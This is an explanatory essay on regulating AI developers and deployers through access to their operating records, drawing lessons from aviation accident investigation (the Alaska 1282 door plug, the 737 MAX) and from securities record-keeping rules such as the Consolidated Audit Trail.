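# Global supervision of AI design, production and deployment through access to operating records

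## What supervision through records means

Supervision through operating records is a form of AI regulation in which a public body, the supervisor, reads the records that firms keep of how they build, change, test and use their AI systems, and can order changes based on what it finds. An operating record is any trace of this work, made by a person or a machine, such as the settings of a training run, a test report, or the email in which a manager approved a release. Officials have long overseen banks this way. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research group GovAI, Wills describes two elements of the method. Supervisors can obtain non-public information without opening a formal investigation, and they can choose how to act on it, for example by giving informal advice, delaying a launch or imposing a penalty.

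Supervision through records is meant to catch problems early and to trace harm back to the people and decisions behind it. Tracing harm is difficult with AI because several firms usually handle a system before it affects anyone, and because a trained model contains no readable list of instructions that would explain its behaviour.

### How an AI system comes into use

An AI model is a mathematical network whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose model into stages that overlap in practice. The developer, the firm that designs and trains the model, first gathers text, images and other data and filters out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network,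 and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own the chips, while others rent them from a cloud host, a company that runs computers for its customers.

In post-training, developers then adapt the raw model to its purpose. They train it further on chosen examples, reward the outputs they want, and test it, repeating these steps until they are satisfied with the results. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability.

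Developers build models into systems to make products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An agent is a system that takes actions with software tools over many steps. The developer may keep the finished system for its own staff, sell access to it over the internet, or release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. The deployer is the firm or public body that puts a system to use, and the user is whoever types the request or reads the answer. Someone who is neither may bear the consequences.

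| Stage | Who does the work | Typical records |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Developer, data suppliers | Sources, licences, filtering rules |
| Pre-training | Developer, often on a cloud host's chips | Training settings, computing used, saved versions |
| Post-training and testing | Developer, sometimes outside testers | Example sets, human feedback, test results |
| Building the system | Developer or deployer | Written instructions, connected tools, filters |
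| Release | Developer and deployer | Approvals, conditions, dates |
| Use and updating | Deployer, users, cloud host, developer | Logs, complaints, later changes |

Different organisations hold the records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) starts from the fact that no single organisation controls a model's whole life cycle. Open weights add to this problem, because a deployer can run the model on its own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used.

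### Inspection, audit and investigation

Record-keeping serves accountability only if someone has a right to an explanation. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe et al., 2025) uses a standard definition from political science, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum to which the actor owes an account. What the records must contain depends on who the forum is.

A supervisor inspects routinely, usually before anything has gone wrong. In mid-2026, for example, American bank regulators were asking banks about their AI vendors, including whether a bank could leave a vendor whose system suffered a safety breach, according to unnamed sources in The Daily Record (2026). The regulators did not have to accuse a bank of anything before asking. An online essay, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, explains that financial supervisors mostly judge whether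 a firm manages its risks competently, and examine the underlying data when an answer looks inadequate or the question matters enough. For that they need regular records in a stable form, so that they can spot changes from one month to the next.

An auditor is an independent expert who checks a firm's claims or practices and reports a conclusion. The role itself gives auditors no power to order a firm to do anything. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing was used to build a model, from evaluation, which assesses systems and practices against a standard. How much an auditor can confirm depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also shows its internal workings. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer,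 with access close to an employee's.

An investigator reconstructs why a particular incident happened and must rely on evidence that already exists. Supervisors and auditors are often less constrained, since a supervisor who finds a gap in the records can tell the firm to start recording. Because an investigator can't fill such a gap after the incident, aircraft carry flight recorders on every trip and exchanges keep audit trails of ordinary trades. The counterpart in AI is the log, a timestamped record that a system makes automatically while it runs. A transcript is the full log of one run of an agent, including its instructions, reasoning, actions and results. An audit trail is a set of linked records from which someone can rebuild an event step by step. It should be tamper-evident, meaning that any later change to it is detectable.

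Logs alone would not be enough for any of the three. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records *from* a system, which describe what it did, from records *about* it, which describe how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. Firms already keep many records of both kinds. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners, 87 of whom worked in organisations that automatically record information about their algorithmic systems. But the most common reason for recording it was to monitor or improve performance, and only 11 practitioners reported any outside query or challenge about the records. The sample came from an online recruitment platform and most respondents had five years' experience or less, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, they suggest that a supervisor would find plenty of records, but that outsiders have never had to rely on most of them.

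### The chain from a refused loan to a breached duty

Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back to the system version, the decision and the person or firm behind it. Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, argues that this means establishing how a system came to be built and for what purpose, as well as how it worked. Similarly, a design principle in American federal security guidance, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), calls for tracing security-relevant actions "to the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken".

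In an invented example, a nurse applies to her bank for a car loan in May and is refused within a minute. The bank's AI system, built on an outside developer's model, estimates applicants' income from six months of account statements. The nurse has been on parental leave, living on a state benefit. The bank's lending rules count that benefit as income, but the system estimated her income at zero.

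The chain begins with **the harmful event**, which here is the refusal of a particular applicant and the reason it was wrong. Unless the bank ties her complaint to a particular decision, it has not identified an incident, and nobody will notice if the same error affected four hundred other parents.

**The action in the log** comes next. Suppose the log shows that the system read the statements at 14:02, entered an income of zero and sent the refusal without a clerk opening the file. Without that entry, the bank cannot tell a fault in the AI from a clerk's mistake or a corrupted statement, and each party has reason to blame another.

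**The system version and its settings** come third. In April the bank had moved to a newer version of the model and, at the same time, shortened the written instructions that accompany each application, removing a line about state benefits. This is probably the easiest link to lose, because software changes often. If the bank has quietly restored the line by June, an engineer who runs the nurse's statements through the current system will get the right answer and conclude that nothing was ever wrong.

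The chain so far explains a malfunction, but blame depends on **the test results that people had at the time**. Suppose a mid-April report recorded that the new set-up misread benefit income in 9 of 60 trial applications. The bank then knew about the problem, or should have known. If the report had covered benefit income properly and found no errors, the same refusal would look much more like bad luck. When no dated test record survives, a careless firm can claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem, and a firm that did check for it has no way to prove that.

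In this example, **the person who approved release** was the head of consumer lending, who signed a waiver allowing the system to go live on condition that engineers fixed the benefit problem by July. Without the waiver, responsibility would be divided among the developer, the bank's engineers and a committee so that nobody was accountable, or the most junior person involved would be blamed.

The last link is **the duty breached**, which is found in a statute, a licence, a contract or the bank's own rules, not in machine logs. For example, the bank's policy may have forbidden release above a 2 percent error rate, or equal-treatment law may protect people on parental leave. Without a duty, even a full history of the mistake gives no ground for holding anyone to account. A duty can also shift part of the blame to the developer, if the developer knew of the flaw and its contract obliged it to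 warn customers.

Supervision through records requires common labels, so that an investigator can confirm that the "version 4.1" in the test report is the one in the log. In *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, Buckley, Byrne and colleagues propose unique identifiers for AI operators and their systems across countries, modelled on the codes that already identify legal entities in finance. Current practice falls far short of this. Ojewale and colleagues describe a scenario similar to the nurse's, in which a bank's assistant steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage, and observe that the information an investigator would need is often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

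They also concede that even a perfect audit trail shows the order of events without proving that one caused another. Both the missing line and the new model version came before the nurse's refusal. To separate their effects, someone would have to rerun her statements under the old and new instructions on both versions of the model, which is possible only if the bank and the developer have kept the statements, both sets of instructions and both model versions.

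### Why published reports cannot do this work

Twelve AI developers issued or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Developers also commonly release new models with a system card that describes tests and known weaknesses. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, lists these practices with some approval but notes, "Nobody independent checks that the process happened."

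A card also describes a model or system only as it was at release. The developer's card for the nurse's case could be accurate and still be useless, because the fault arose later, when the bank edited its instructions. Developers may never publish descriptions of systems they use only in-house. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers of a published test result can seldom tell under what conditions the test was run, or whether the company softened or withheld unfavourable findings.

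Publishing more would help with some of this, but not everything can be published safely. Developers withhold certain details about chemical and biological threats, for example, because those details could help an attacker. Someone has to read such material in confidence and report their conclusions to everyone else.

### The worries about compulsory access

Developers' most obvious objection is that supervision could expose their trade secrets. This is a fair concern, because a rival that learned how a leading model was trained could save a lot of money. Yet companies routinely open sensitive files to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under strict terms, and *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that supervisors would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among the most valuable secrets. Theft is a harder problem, and Wills accepts that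 hackers may target a supervisor because it has access to company information. Supervisors could reduce that risk, though not remove it, by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's premises instead of taking copies away.

Privacy raises a different problem, because the records expose customers and staff. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging data about an interaction in preference to its raw text. That is sensible as a default, although in the nurse's case an investigator needs the raw bank statements. Staff may also resist heavy monitoring in ways that damage the records. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 of the 100 respondents said that employees had tried to push back against record-keeping or evade it, and one described people altering data in bulk to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit.

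*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* acknowledges that permanent teams for individual firms are very expensive, but defends them by arguing that only three to six American companies work at the frontier. That argument does not apply to every bank, hospital and employer that deploys AI, so deployers would need much lighter supervision. Industry's concern about the burden is already shaping policy. Buckley and colleagues report that when the European Commission asked in late 2025 how to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, Meta asked it to "pause the implementation".

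The hardest question is who controls the supervisor. Officials can come to see matters as the firm does, through years of daily contact or because they hope for better-paid jobs in industry. The discretion that makes supervision flexible also makes such capture more damaging. The opposite danger is too much government control. In the United States, Gadinis argues, a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House, so a president could dismiss any AI regulator at will.

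Who should supervise AI is still disputed. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American securities brokers under a public regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued the same month that the effectiveness of such a body would depend on its design. Steele (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue, in an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Gadinis would prefer to have an independent board write the standards and auditors check compliance. Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors, under public oversight, partly to avoid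 concentrating power over AI in one institution.

Every proposed arrangement is vulnerable to capture by industry, government or both. Dividing the work among several bodies offers some protection, because someone would have to capture more than one of them. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues designed can also help, because it can log each export of evidence, including who inspected what and when. A court or legislature could use these entries to ask why a supervisor had examined one company every week and left its competitor alone.

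## How aviation records design, manufacture and flight

Aviation has long divided supervision among separate bodies. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft and inspects the firms that build and fly them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot order changes. Many other countries have two similar agencies because they follow standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that also audits how well states apply them.

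### Approving the design, the factory and the aircraft

The type certificate covers an aircraft's design. Under the American rules, published online in the eCFR, the manufacturer must submit drawings, test reports and calculations to show that the design meets the safety standards. If the standards don't cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer must then fly the aircraft for at least 150 hours, or 300 if it has a new type of turbine engine. After showing that a test aircraft matches the design, the manufacturer may not change the aircraft without permission before presenting it to the FAA.

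An aircraft's drawings, specifications and manufacturing processes form its type design, against which anyone can later compare the finished aircraft. The manufacturer keeps these records. The FAA and the NTSB can ask to examine the type certificate, which legally includes the type design. The certificate has no expiry date, but a manufacturer must apply for a new one if it proposes a change so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again. Smaller changes need only an amendment.

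The production certificate covers the factory. To get one, the manufacturer must describe in writing a quality system that ensures every aircraft matches the approved design, with procedures for checking suppliers, recording inspections, handling faulty parts and conducting internal audits. It must also name a manager responsible for all production, keep quality records for at least five years, or ten for critical components, and tell the FAA immediately about any change to the quality system that might affect airworthiness. FAA inspectors may examine the factory, its technical data and its products, and may watch tests at suppliers.

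Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The owner of a new aircraft from a certified factory is entitled to one without further proof, although the FAA may inspect the aircraft first. This saves a lot of work, but an aircraft can enter service with an unnoticed mistake if the factory fails to record it.

From then on, most of the record-keeping falls to the airline, which needs its own operating approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance recording requirements* (2008) require an airline to keep the records that justify each return to service after maintenance, along with the aircraft's total flying time. The eCFR's *Maintenance log* rule also requires anyone who deals with a failure critical to flight safety to record the work in the aircraft's log. The FAA and the NTSB may inspect an airline's maintenance records, and the airline passes the long-term ones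 to the buyer when it sells the aircraft.

### What the recorders capture

Airliners carry two crash-protected recorders. The eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* requires the flight data recorder to store measurements such as speed, altitude, engine power and control positions in a digital form that investigators can readily retrieve. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, radio traffic and background noise. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that investigators can use sounds from a microphone above the pilots to work out engine speed or when the wheels came down.

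Both devices keep their memory chips in an insulated metal capsule, usually near the tail, where the impact tends to be weakest. The capsule must withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C and a month under deep-sea pressure. A beacon helps searchers find the capsule underwater.

| | Flight data recorder | Cockpit voice recorder | Quick access recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
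| Contents | Measurements from the aircraft | Speech and cockpit sounds | Measurements from the aircraft |
| Minimum length | 25 hours | 2 hours, rising to 25 | None |
| Crash protection | Required | Required | Not required |
| Usual reader | Accident investigators | Accident investigators | The airline's safety staff |

Voice recorders work as a loop, erasing the oldest sound to make room for the newest. Those in use in 1966 held 30 minutes, and later ones held two hours. Two hours is usually enough after a crash, because the loss of power stops the recorder, but it is often too little after a near miss, because the aircraft lands safely and may fly again before anyone reports the event. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over aircraft waiting there. The notification came 46 hours later, and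 by then the recorder had erased the pilots' conversation.

ICAO had already adopted a 25-hour standard in 2016, for large commercial aircraft built from 2021, and the European Union set the same date. In the United States, the NTSB recommended 25 hours in 2018, Congress required it in May 2024, and the FAA issued its final rule in February 2026. The requirement applies to airliners built since 16 May 2025. For other new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder, it takes effect in February 2027 if they weigh 27 tonnes or more, and in February 2029 if they are lighter. Operators must also refit their existing airliners by May 2030.

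Cost was a minor obstacle for new aircraft, since the FAA estimated that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one. Refitting costs about $25,000 per aircraft, or $582 million in equipment for the 23,273 American aircraft that carry voice recorders. The FAA did not estimate the benefits in dollars, because it could not predict which accidents a longer recording would help prevent. But the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered because a recorder had erased the relevant sound.

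Investigators seldom need to open a crash-protected recorder. Day to day, airlines learn more from flight data monitoring, which means checking measurements downloaded from ordinary flights for warning signs, such as landings that were too fast. ICAO standards require this for large airliners, while in the United States it is voluntary. The data typically come from a quick access recorder, which needs no armour because it isn't meant to survive a crash. Analysts normally remove the pilots' names, and the FAA is not allowed to use the data to punish anyone except for criminal or deliberate acts.

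### Investigating without blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, sets the rules for accident investigation. The country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered or operated the aircraft may take part. Investigators must be independent of the regulator, since they may have to criticise it. Their sole aim is to prevent further accidents, and separate proceedings deal with blame.

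A drawback of the NTSB's independence is that a regulator can ignore its advice. The NTSB has argued for more than three decades that children under two should have their own restraints on aircraft, but the FAA has consistently declined to require them.

Annex 13 also restricts the use of recordings and witness statements for purposes other than investigation. Before a country releases them to a prosecutor, for example, a competent authority must decide that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. American regulations bar the FAA from using voice recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. Federal law lets the NTSB publish transcripts but not the audio, and bars the use of its conclusions about an accident in lawsuits for damages.

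Pilots doubt that such protections are enough. Of the 114 submissions the FAA received on the 25-hour rule, 37 raised privacy. The Teamsters union warned that crews would speak less freely, which could itself cause accidents. The Independent Pilots Association complained that some countries already use recordings to prosecute crews, contrary to Annex 13. The FAA replied that nobody had reported it misusing a recording, but conceded that it has no control over what an airline does with a recorder after the airline gets it back.

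People who want to hold someone liable must repeat much of the investigators' work. A bereaved family's lawyers can use the factual material that the NTSB publishes, but they need their own experts to argue about the cause, and a judge decides whether they may hear the cockpit audio. Companies also learn the evidence earlier than claimants do, because the NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines assist its investigations for their technical knowledge but excludes people who represent claimants. Companies that take part must keep the findings confidential. When Boeing disclosed details of the door-plug investigation to journalists in June 2024, the NTSB cut off its access to further investigative information.

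The trade-off is probably worthwhile where only candid witnesses can explain what went wrong. But investigators do not always get candour in return, as they found at Boeing's factory.

### The door plug on Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 at nearly 15,000 feet, about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening for an emergency exit that an airline does not need. All 177 people on board survived, eight of them with minor injuries. The NTSB concluded that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

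The fuselage had reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, on 31 August 2023. The next day, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug and asked the fuselage's supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, to fix them. On 6 September a Spirit contractor wrongly recorded that he had replaced the rivets. According to Spirit, he had confused two aircraft. The false entry did no harm because Boeing's quality staff inspected the rivets and found only fresh paint.

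Workers had to open the plug to replace the rivets. Boeing required a "removal record" whenever workers disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. The record would have cancelled the earlier acceptance, listed the steps for restoring the plug and called for a new inspection. An entry in Boeing's internal message tracker on 17 September read, "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." By the next morning, someone had opened the plug without writing a removal record.

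Someone closed the door plug without its bolts on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty. A quality inspector signed off the rivet job the next day. Her task was to confirm that every step on file was signed, which did not involve looking at the aircraft, and interior panels already covered the plug. Because there was no record of the plug's removal, nothing on file prompted an inspection of the bolts. Over the aircraft's 154 flights, the plug gradually moved upward.

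Investigators reconstructed these events largely from badge logs, timecards, text messages and other records that Boeing had not kept for that purpose. One text included a photograph of the closed plug with bolts missing from all three visible positions. Factory video might have shown who was responsible, but Boeing kept it for only 30 days. None of the workers who gave statements said they knew who had opened or closed the plug. One door-team leader told investigators that he felt exposed to reprisals while Boeing looked for the people involved. The NTSB does not assign blame, but it can't control what an employer does.

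The physical evidence was better. Bolts would have damaged the edges of their holes as the plug tore free, but the holes showed no such damage. The quick access recorder, which the law did not require, held measurements from the last nine flights, and Boeing engineers used them to estimate how ordinary vibration could have shifted an unbolted plug.

The pilots landed 14 minutes after the panel blew out, but nobody cut power to the voice recorder in time, although the airline instructed crews to do so in its manual. As a result, the surviving audio began more than an hour after landing. The flight data survived, but without the audio from the emergency, the NTSB could not establish why the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to hear each other. A 25-hour recorder would have preserved that audio even with the power left on.

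The FAA could have spotted the wider problem, because it had the legal power to inspect the factory's records. Boeing's instructions for removing parts ran to more than 50 pages, with more about when a removal record was unnecessary than when it was needed. Boeing had substantively revised them 11 times in ten years. They had also featured in 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023, and the FAA had accepted Boeing's remedy each time. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which mentioned the instructions. The agency's planning software apparently did not connect old cases with new audits, and the agency normally destroyed enforcement records after five years. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

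The missing removal record was only part of the problem. Workers had created removal records for plugs on six other aircraft since 2022, so the procedure could work. But NTSB board member Michael Graham doubted that Boeing's systems would have prevented a similar accident even if its workers had documented this removal and replaced the bolts. The instructions were confusing, the training was informal, and the only door-team member with experience opening plugs was on leave.

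### Delegated approval and the 737 MAX

The door plug failure was a production failure. The aircraft, a 737-9, belongs to the 737 MAX family, whose design had already caused two crashes within five months.

Certifying an airliner requires far more technical checks than the FAA has staff to perform. In 2023 it had only 23 inspectors and 11 engineers overseeing Boeing, according to the NTSB. American law therefore lets the agency delegate many checks to the manufacturer. Selected Boeing employees review their colleagues' work on the government's behalf, while Boeing continues to pay them.

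Boeing obtained approval for the MAX by amending a type certificate from the 1960s. The new model had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected its handling in certain manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated it was too high. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended the software to lower speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far as before.

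The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. At Boeing's request, the FAA had also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

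The FAA had many documents about MCAS, but its engineers relied on ones that described an earlier, weaker version. Delegation made the discrepancy harder to notice because the people who knew most about the change worked for the company seeking approval, which was racing a competitor to market. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

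Abolishing delegation would be unrealistic because the FAA would need thousands of engineers with up-to-date knowledge of each manufacturer's designs. A narrower remedy is to let the company do the testing but make its approval lapse whenever the system changes in a way the tests did not cover. The crash investigations did not prevent the Justice Department from charging Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA. The department cited internal messages between two Boeing pilots. The evidence of what Boeing had concealed came from office records, which Annex 13 does not protect as it does cockpit recordings.

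### What carries over to AI

The removal record would be easy to adapt to AI. When an engineer deletes a line from an AI system's instructions, as happened at the bank that refused the nurse's loan, testers may already have accepted the system with that line in place. A rule could require a record of every such change and cancel the acceptance until someone retests the system and signs for the result. Software firms could enforce this rule more easily than Boeing, because they can set their release tools to block any change that lacks a record, whereas a factory can't easily stop a worker from removing a part without one.

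Aviation also offers a way to decide how long to keep logs, based on how long problems take to come to light. Two hours of cockpit sound was too little because near misses were often discovered a day or more later. A wrongly refused loan may not come to light for months, so a bank that kept its AI logs for only 25 hours, as cockpit recorders do, would lose the evidence long before anyone asked for it. Storage is cheap enough in both fields, but AI logs raise a harder privacy problem because a chatbot's logs may contain the medical and financial worries of millions of customers, while a cockpit recorder captures a few professionals at work.

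The type certificate is much harder to transfer to AI. It depends on a design that stays fixed long enough to test and then changes slowly, so that engineers can assess each amendment. They can usually show that a new seat doesn't affect the wing. Developers can't yet show that training a language model to improve one skill leaves its other behaviour unchanged. Some also change their models or instructions every week. Hardly any updates could be released if each needed a full investigation, but without any investigation the certificate would soon describe a system that no longer existed. MCAS illustrates this danger, because Boeing changed the software after its first safety assessment.

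Production matters less for AI. A developer can copy a model exactly, so one customer's copy will not have a defect that another's lacks. The variation comes from deployers, who connect the same model to different tools and data, so a supervisor of AI would have to look for the equivalent of factory faults in those deployments.

Investigators of AI incidents also lack wreckage. In the Renton case, investigators could use the undamaged bolt holes as evidence in place of the missing paperwork, but a deleted log entry may leave no physical trace. Unlike its counterparts in aviation, an accident investigation board for AI could rerun a failure many times at little cost if firms had kept the necessary files.

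Unlike plane crashes, which are rare and obvious, many AI errors are small, frequent and invisible to the person harmed. Examining records only after an accident would miss most of them. Flight data monitoring is a better model for everyday use, because analysts search the records of ordinary flights for signs of trouble. Similarly, a bank could regularly check a sample of refused loan applications, including those from people who never complained.

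## How finance records trades and examines firms

Securities markets need routine monitoring, like airlines' monitoring of flight data, because most misconduct looks like ordinary trading. A broker who buys shares for himself just before filling a client's large order may cost the client only a few cents a share, and the client will probably never know. Regulators therefore require firms to record ordinary business in detail, and they examine the records whether or not anyone has complained.

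In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises brokers and exchanges. The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) are self-regulatory organisations, which also police their own members under SEC oversight.

### The records a broker must keep

SEC Rule 17a-4, set out in the eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, specifies how long brokers must keep each type of record.

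| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily record of trades, customer ledgers | 6 years |
| Individual orders, business messages | 3 years |
| Terms of a customer's account | 6 years after the account closes |
| Compliance manuals, including revisions | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Minutes of company meetings | Life of the firm |

The retention period for a manual starts only when the firm stops using it, so the firm can't discard the instructions its staff were following when a recent trade went wrong.

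The rule also covers changes to software. Brokers run computer reports to spot unusual activity in customers' accounts, and must either keep each report for 18 months or be able to produce it again. If a system change prevents a broker from reproducing a report in its original form, the broker may run the old data through the current system, but must explain every change that affected the result. Under a similar duty, to rerun the nurse's statements in June, the bank that refused her loan would have had to disclose that it had edited the instructions since refusing her.

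Brokers can protect electronic records from tampering by using either storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that the original can be re-created. The SEC (2022) added the second option to a rule that had previously required unalterable storage. Both methods protect only what enters the system, so a broker could follow the storage rules and still have no record of plans its traders made on WhatsApp.

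### Fines for missing messages

Many firms have failed to preserve their employees' business messages. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities arm admitted that its employees, including senior supervisors, had for years discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and private email without preserving the messages. It paid the SEC $125 million.

Cases against much of the industry followed. ThinkAdvisor's *6 must know tips for compliant texting* (2025) quotes a letter in which SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, counted over 90 cases and more than $2.2 billion in penalties. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, SIFMA objected that the SEC held firms almost automatically liable for lost records and was inconsistent about what counts as a business message. Fund managers, who face a similar rule, had the same complaint. Their trade association's statement, ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel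 Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), called the penalties "vastly disproportionate".

Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair during the crackdown, defended it by arguing that records help firms control risk. The courts have so far been unsympathetic to the industry's complaints about vagueness. Choe and Patrone (2026), two lawyers at Milbank, describe a case in which a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss claims over unrecorded messages. However, ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC planned to propose clarifying or removing the test of whether a message relates to a broker's "business as such".

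A clearer test would be fair to firms, but SIFMA also wants to limit the duty to messages that firms exchange with clients. That limit would exclude some of the most useful evidence, such as the messages between Boeing pilots that prosecutors cited in the MCAS case. Engineers at an AI developer would probably discuss a worrying test result among themselves before anyone mentioned it to a client.

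### Examination without suspicion

Section 17 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 allows the SEC to demand a broker's records and send examiners without first showing that the broker did anything wrong. Rule 17a-4 requires the broker to be ready at all times to hand over any electronic record immediately. SEC staff do, however, need a formal order of investigation before they can subpoena documents or testimony. Most examinations end with a letter listing deficiencies and a reply explaining how the firm will fix them, but examiners can pass serious cases to the enforcement staff.

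Supervisors examine banks even more regularly. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least once a year, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Supervisors also keep permanent teams at the largest banks.

Frequent access does not help much if examiners accept whatever the firm gives them without checking it. Bernard Madoff ran an investment business in New York that paid old clients with new clients' money and invented the trades on their statements. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. SEC staff conducted three examinations and two investigations, but never checked his supposed trades with an independent third party. The central depository that holds shares for American brokers could have told them that he did not own what he claimed.

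The SEC had the power to ask the depository but did not use it. Supervisors of AI could make the same mistake by relying on a developer's own account of how much computing it used to train a model. If the developer rented the chips, supervisors could compare that account with the cloud host's separate usage and billing records.

### One order through the Consolidated Audit Trail

The United States does this kind of cross-checking for trades in shares and options through one very large database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Brokers and exchanges report each step of an order to it. The table traces an invented order for 300 shares that an investor in Ohio places through her broker's app.

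| Time | Who reports | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:00.120 | Broker | Receives the investor's order | B1 |
| 10:15:00.135 | Broker | Sends it to a trading firm | B1, R7 |
| 10:15:00.141 | Trading firm | Receives it | R7, T4 |
| 10:15:00.150 | Trading firm | Sends it to an exchange | T4, R9 |
| 10:15:00.152 | Exchange | Receives it | R9, X2 |
| 10:15:00.153 | Exchange | Buys 300 shares for her | X2 |

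Each firm gives the order its own number, here B1, T4 and X2. The routing numbers R7 and R9 link these, because the sender and the receiver both report them. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the database, follows the numbers from one report to the next and gives the whole chain a single identifier. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain approach" in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

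If the trading firm forgot to report receiving the order, R7 would appear only in the broker's report. The firm would have to correct the error, and regulators would get the finished chain at 8 a.m. on the fifth trading day after the trade. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) explains that FINRA CAT used to assign a provisional identifier by 9 p.m. on the next trading day. To save money, it now does this only when the SEC asks.

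Identifiers establish the sequence of events within one chain, but regulators need accurate clocks to compare separate chains. Suppose the broker also bought the same shares for itself at 10:15:00.100, and its customer's order arrived 20 milliseconds later. The broker appears not to have traded ahead of the customer, but only if the clocks on the two computers that recorded those times match. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, and exchanges within a tenth of a millisecond. Two brokers' clocks could therefore differ by 100 milliseconds while meeting the rule, which is five times the gap in this example.

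In November 2026 the SEC proposed putting the brokers' clock standard directly into federal rules. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep logs of the checks for three years. Clocks used only for manual orders could be off by up to a second.

AI agents can also pass work between firms, as when a bank's agent calls a developer's model and then a payment company's software. If each firm logged the same reference number at every handover, an investigator could follow the request across all three and notice when one of them had not recorded its part.

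### What the database costs, and whom it exposes

Regulators spent decades without such a system. They sent brokers paper questionnaires, called blue sheets for their colour, until electronic requests replaced them in the late 1980s. Some markets later built their own audit trails, but combining them was slow and prone to error. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

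Three weeks after that crash, the SEC proposed a single audit trail for all the markets. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, but the exchanges and FINRA did not report full implementation until July 2024. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the database would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million.

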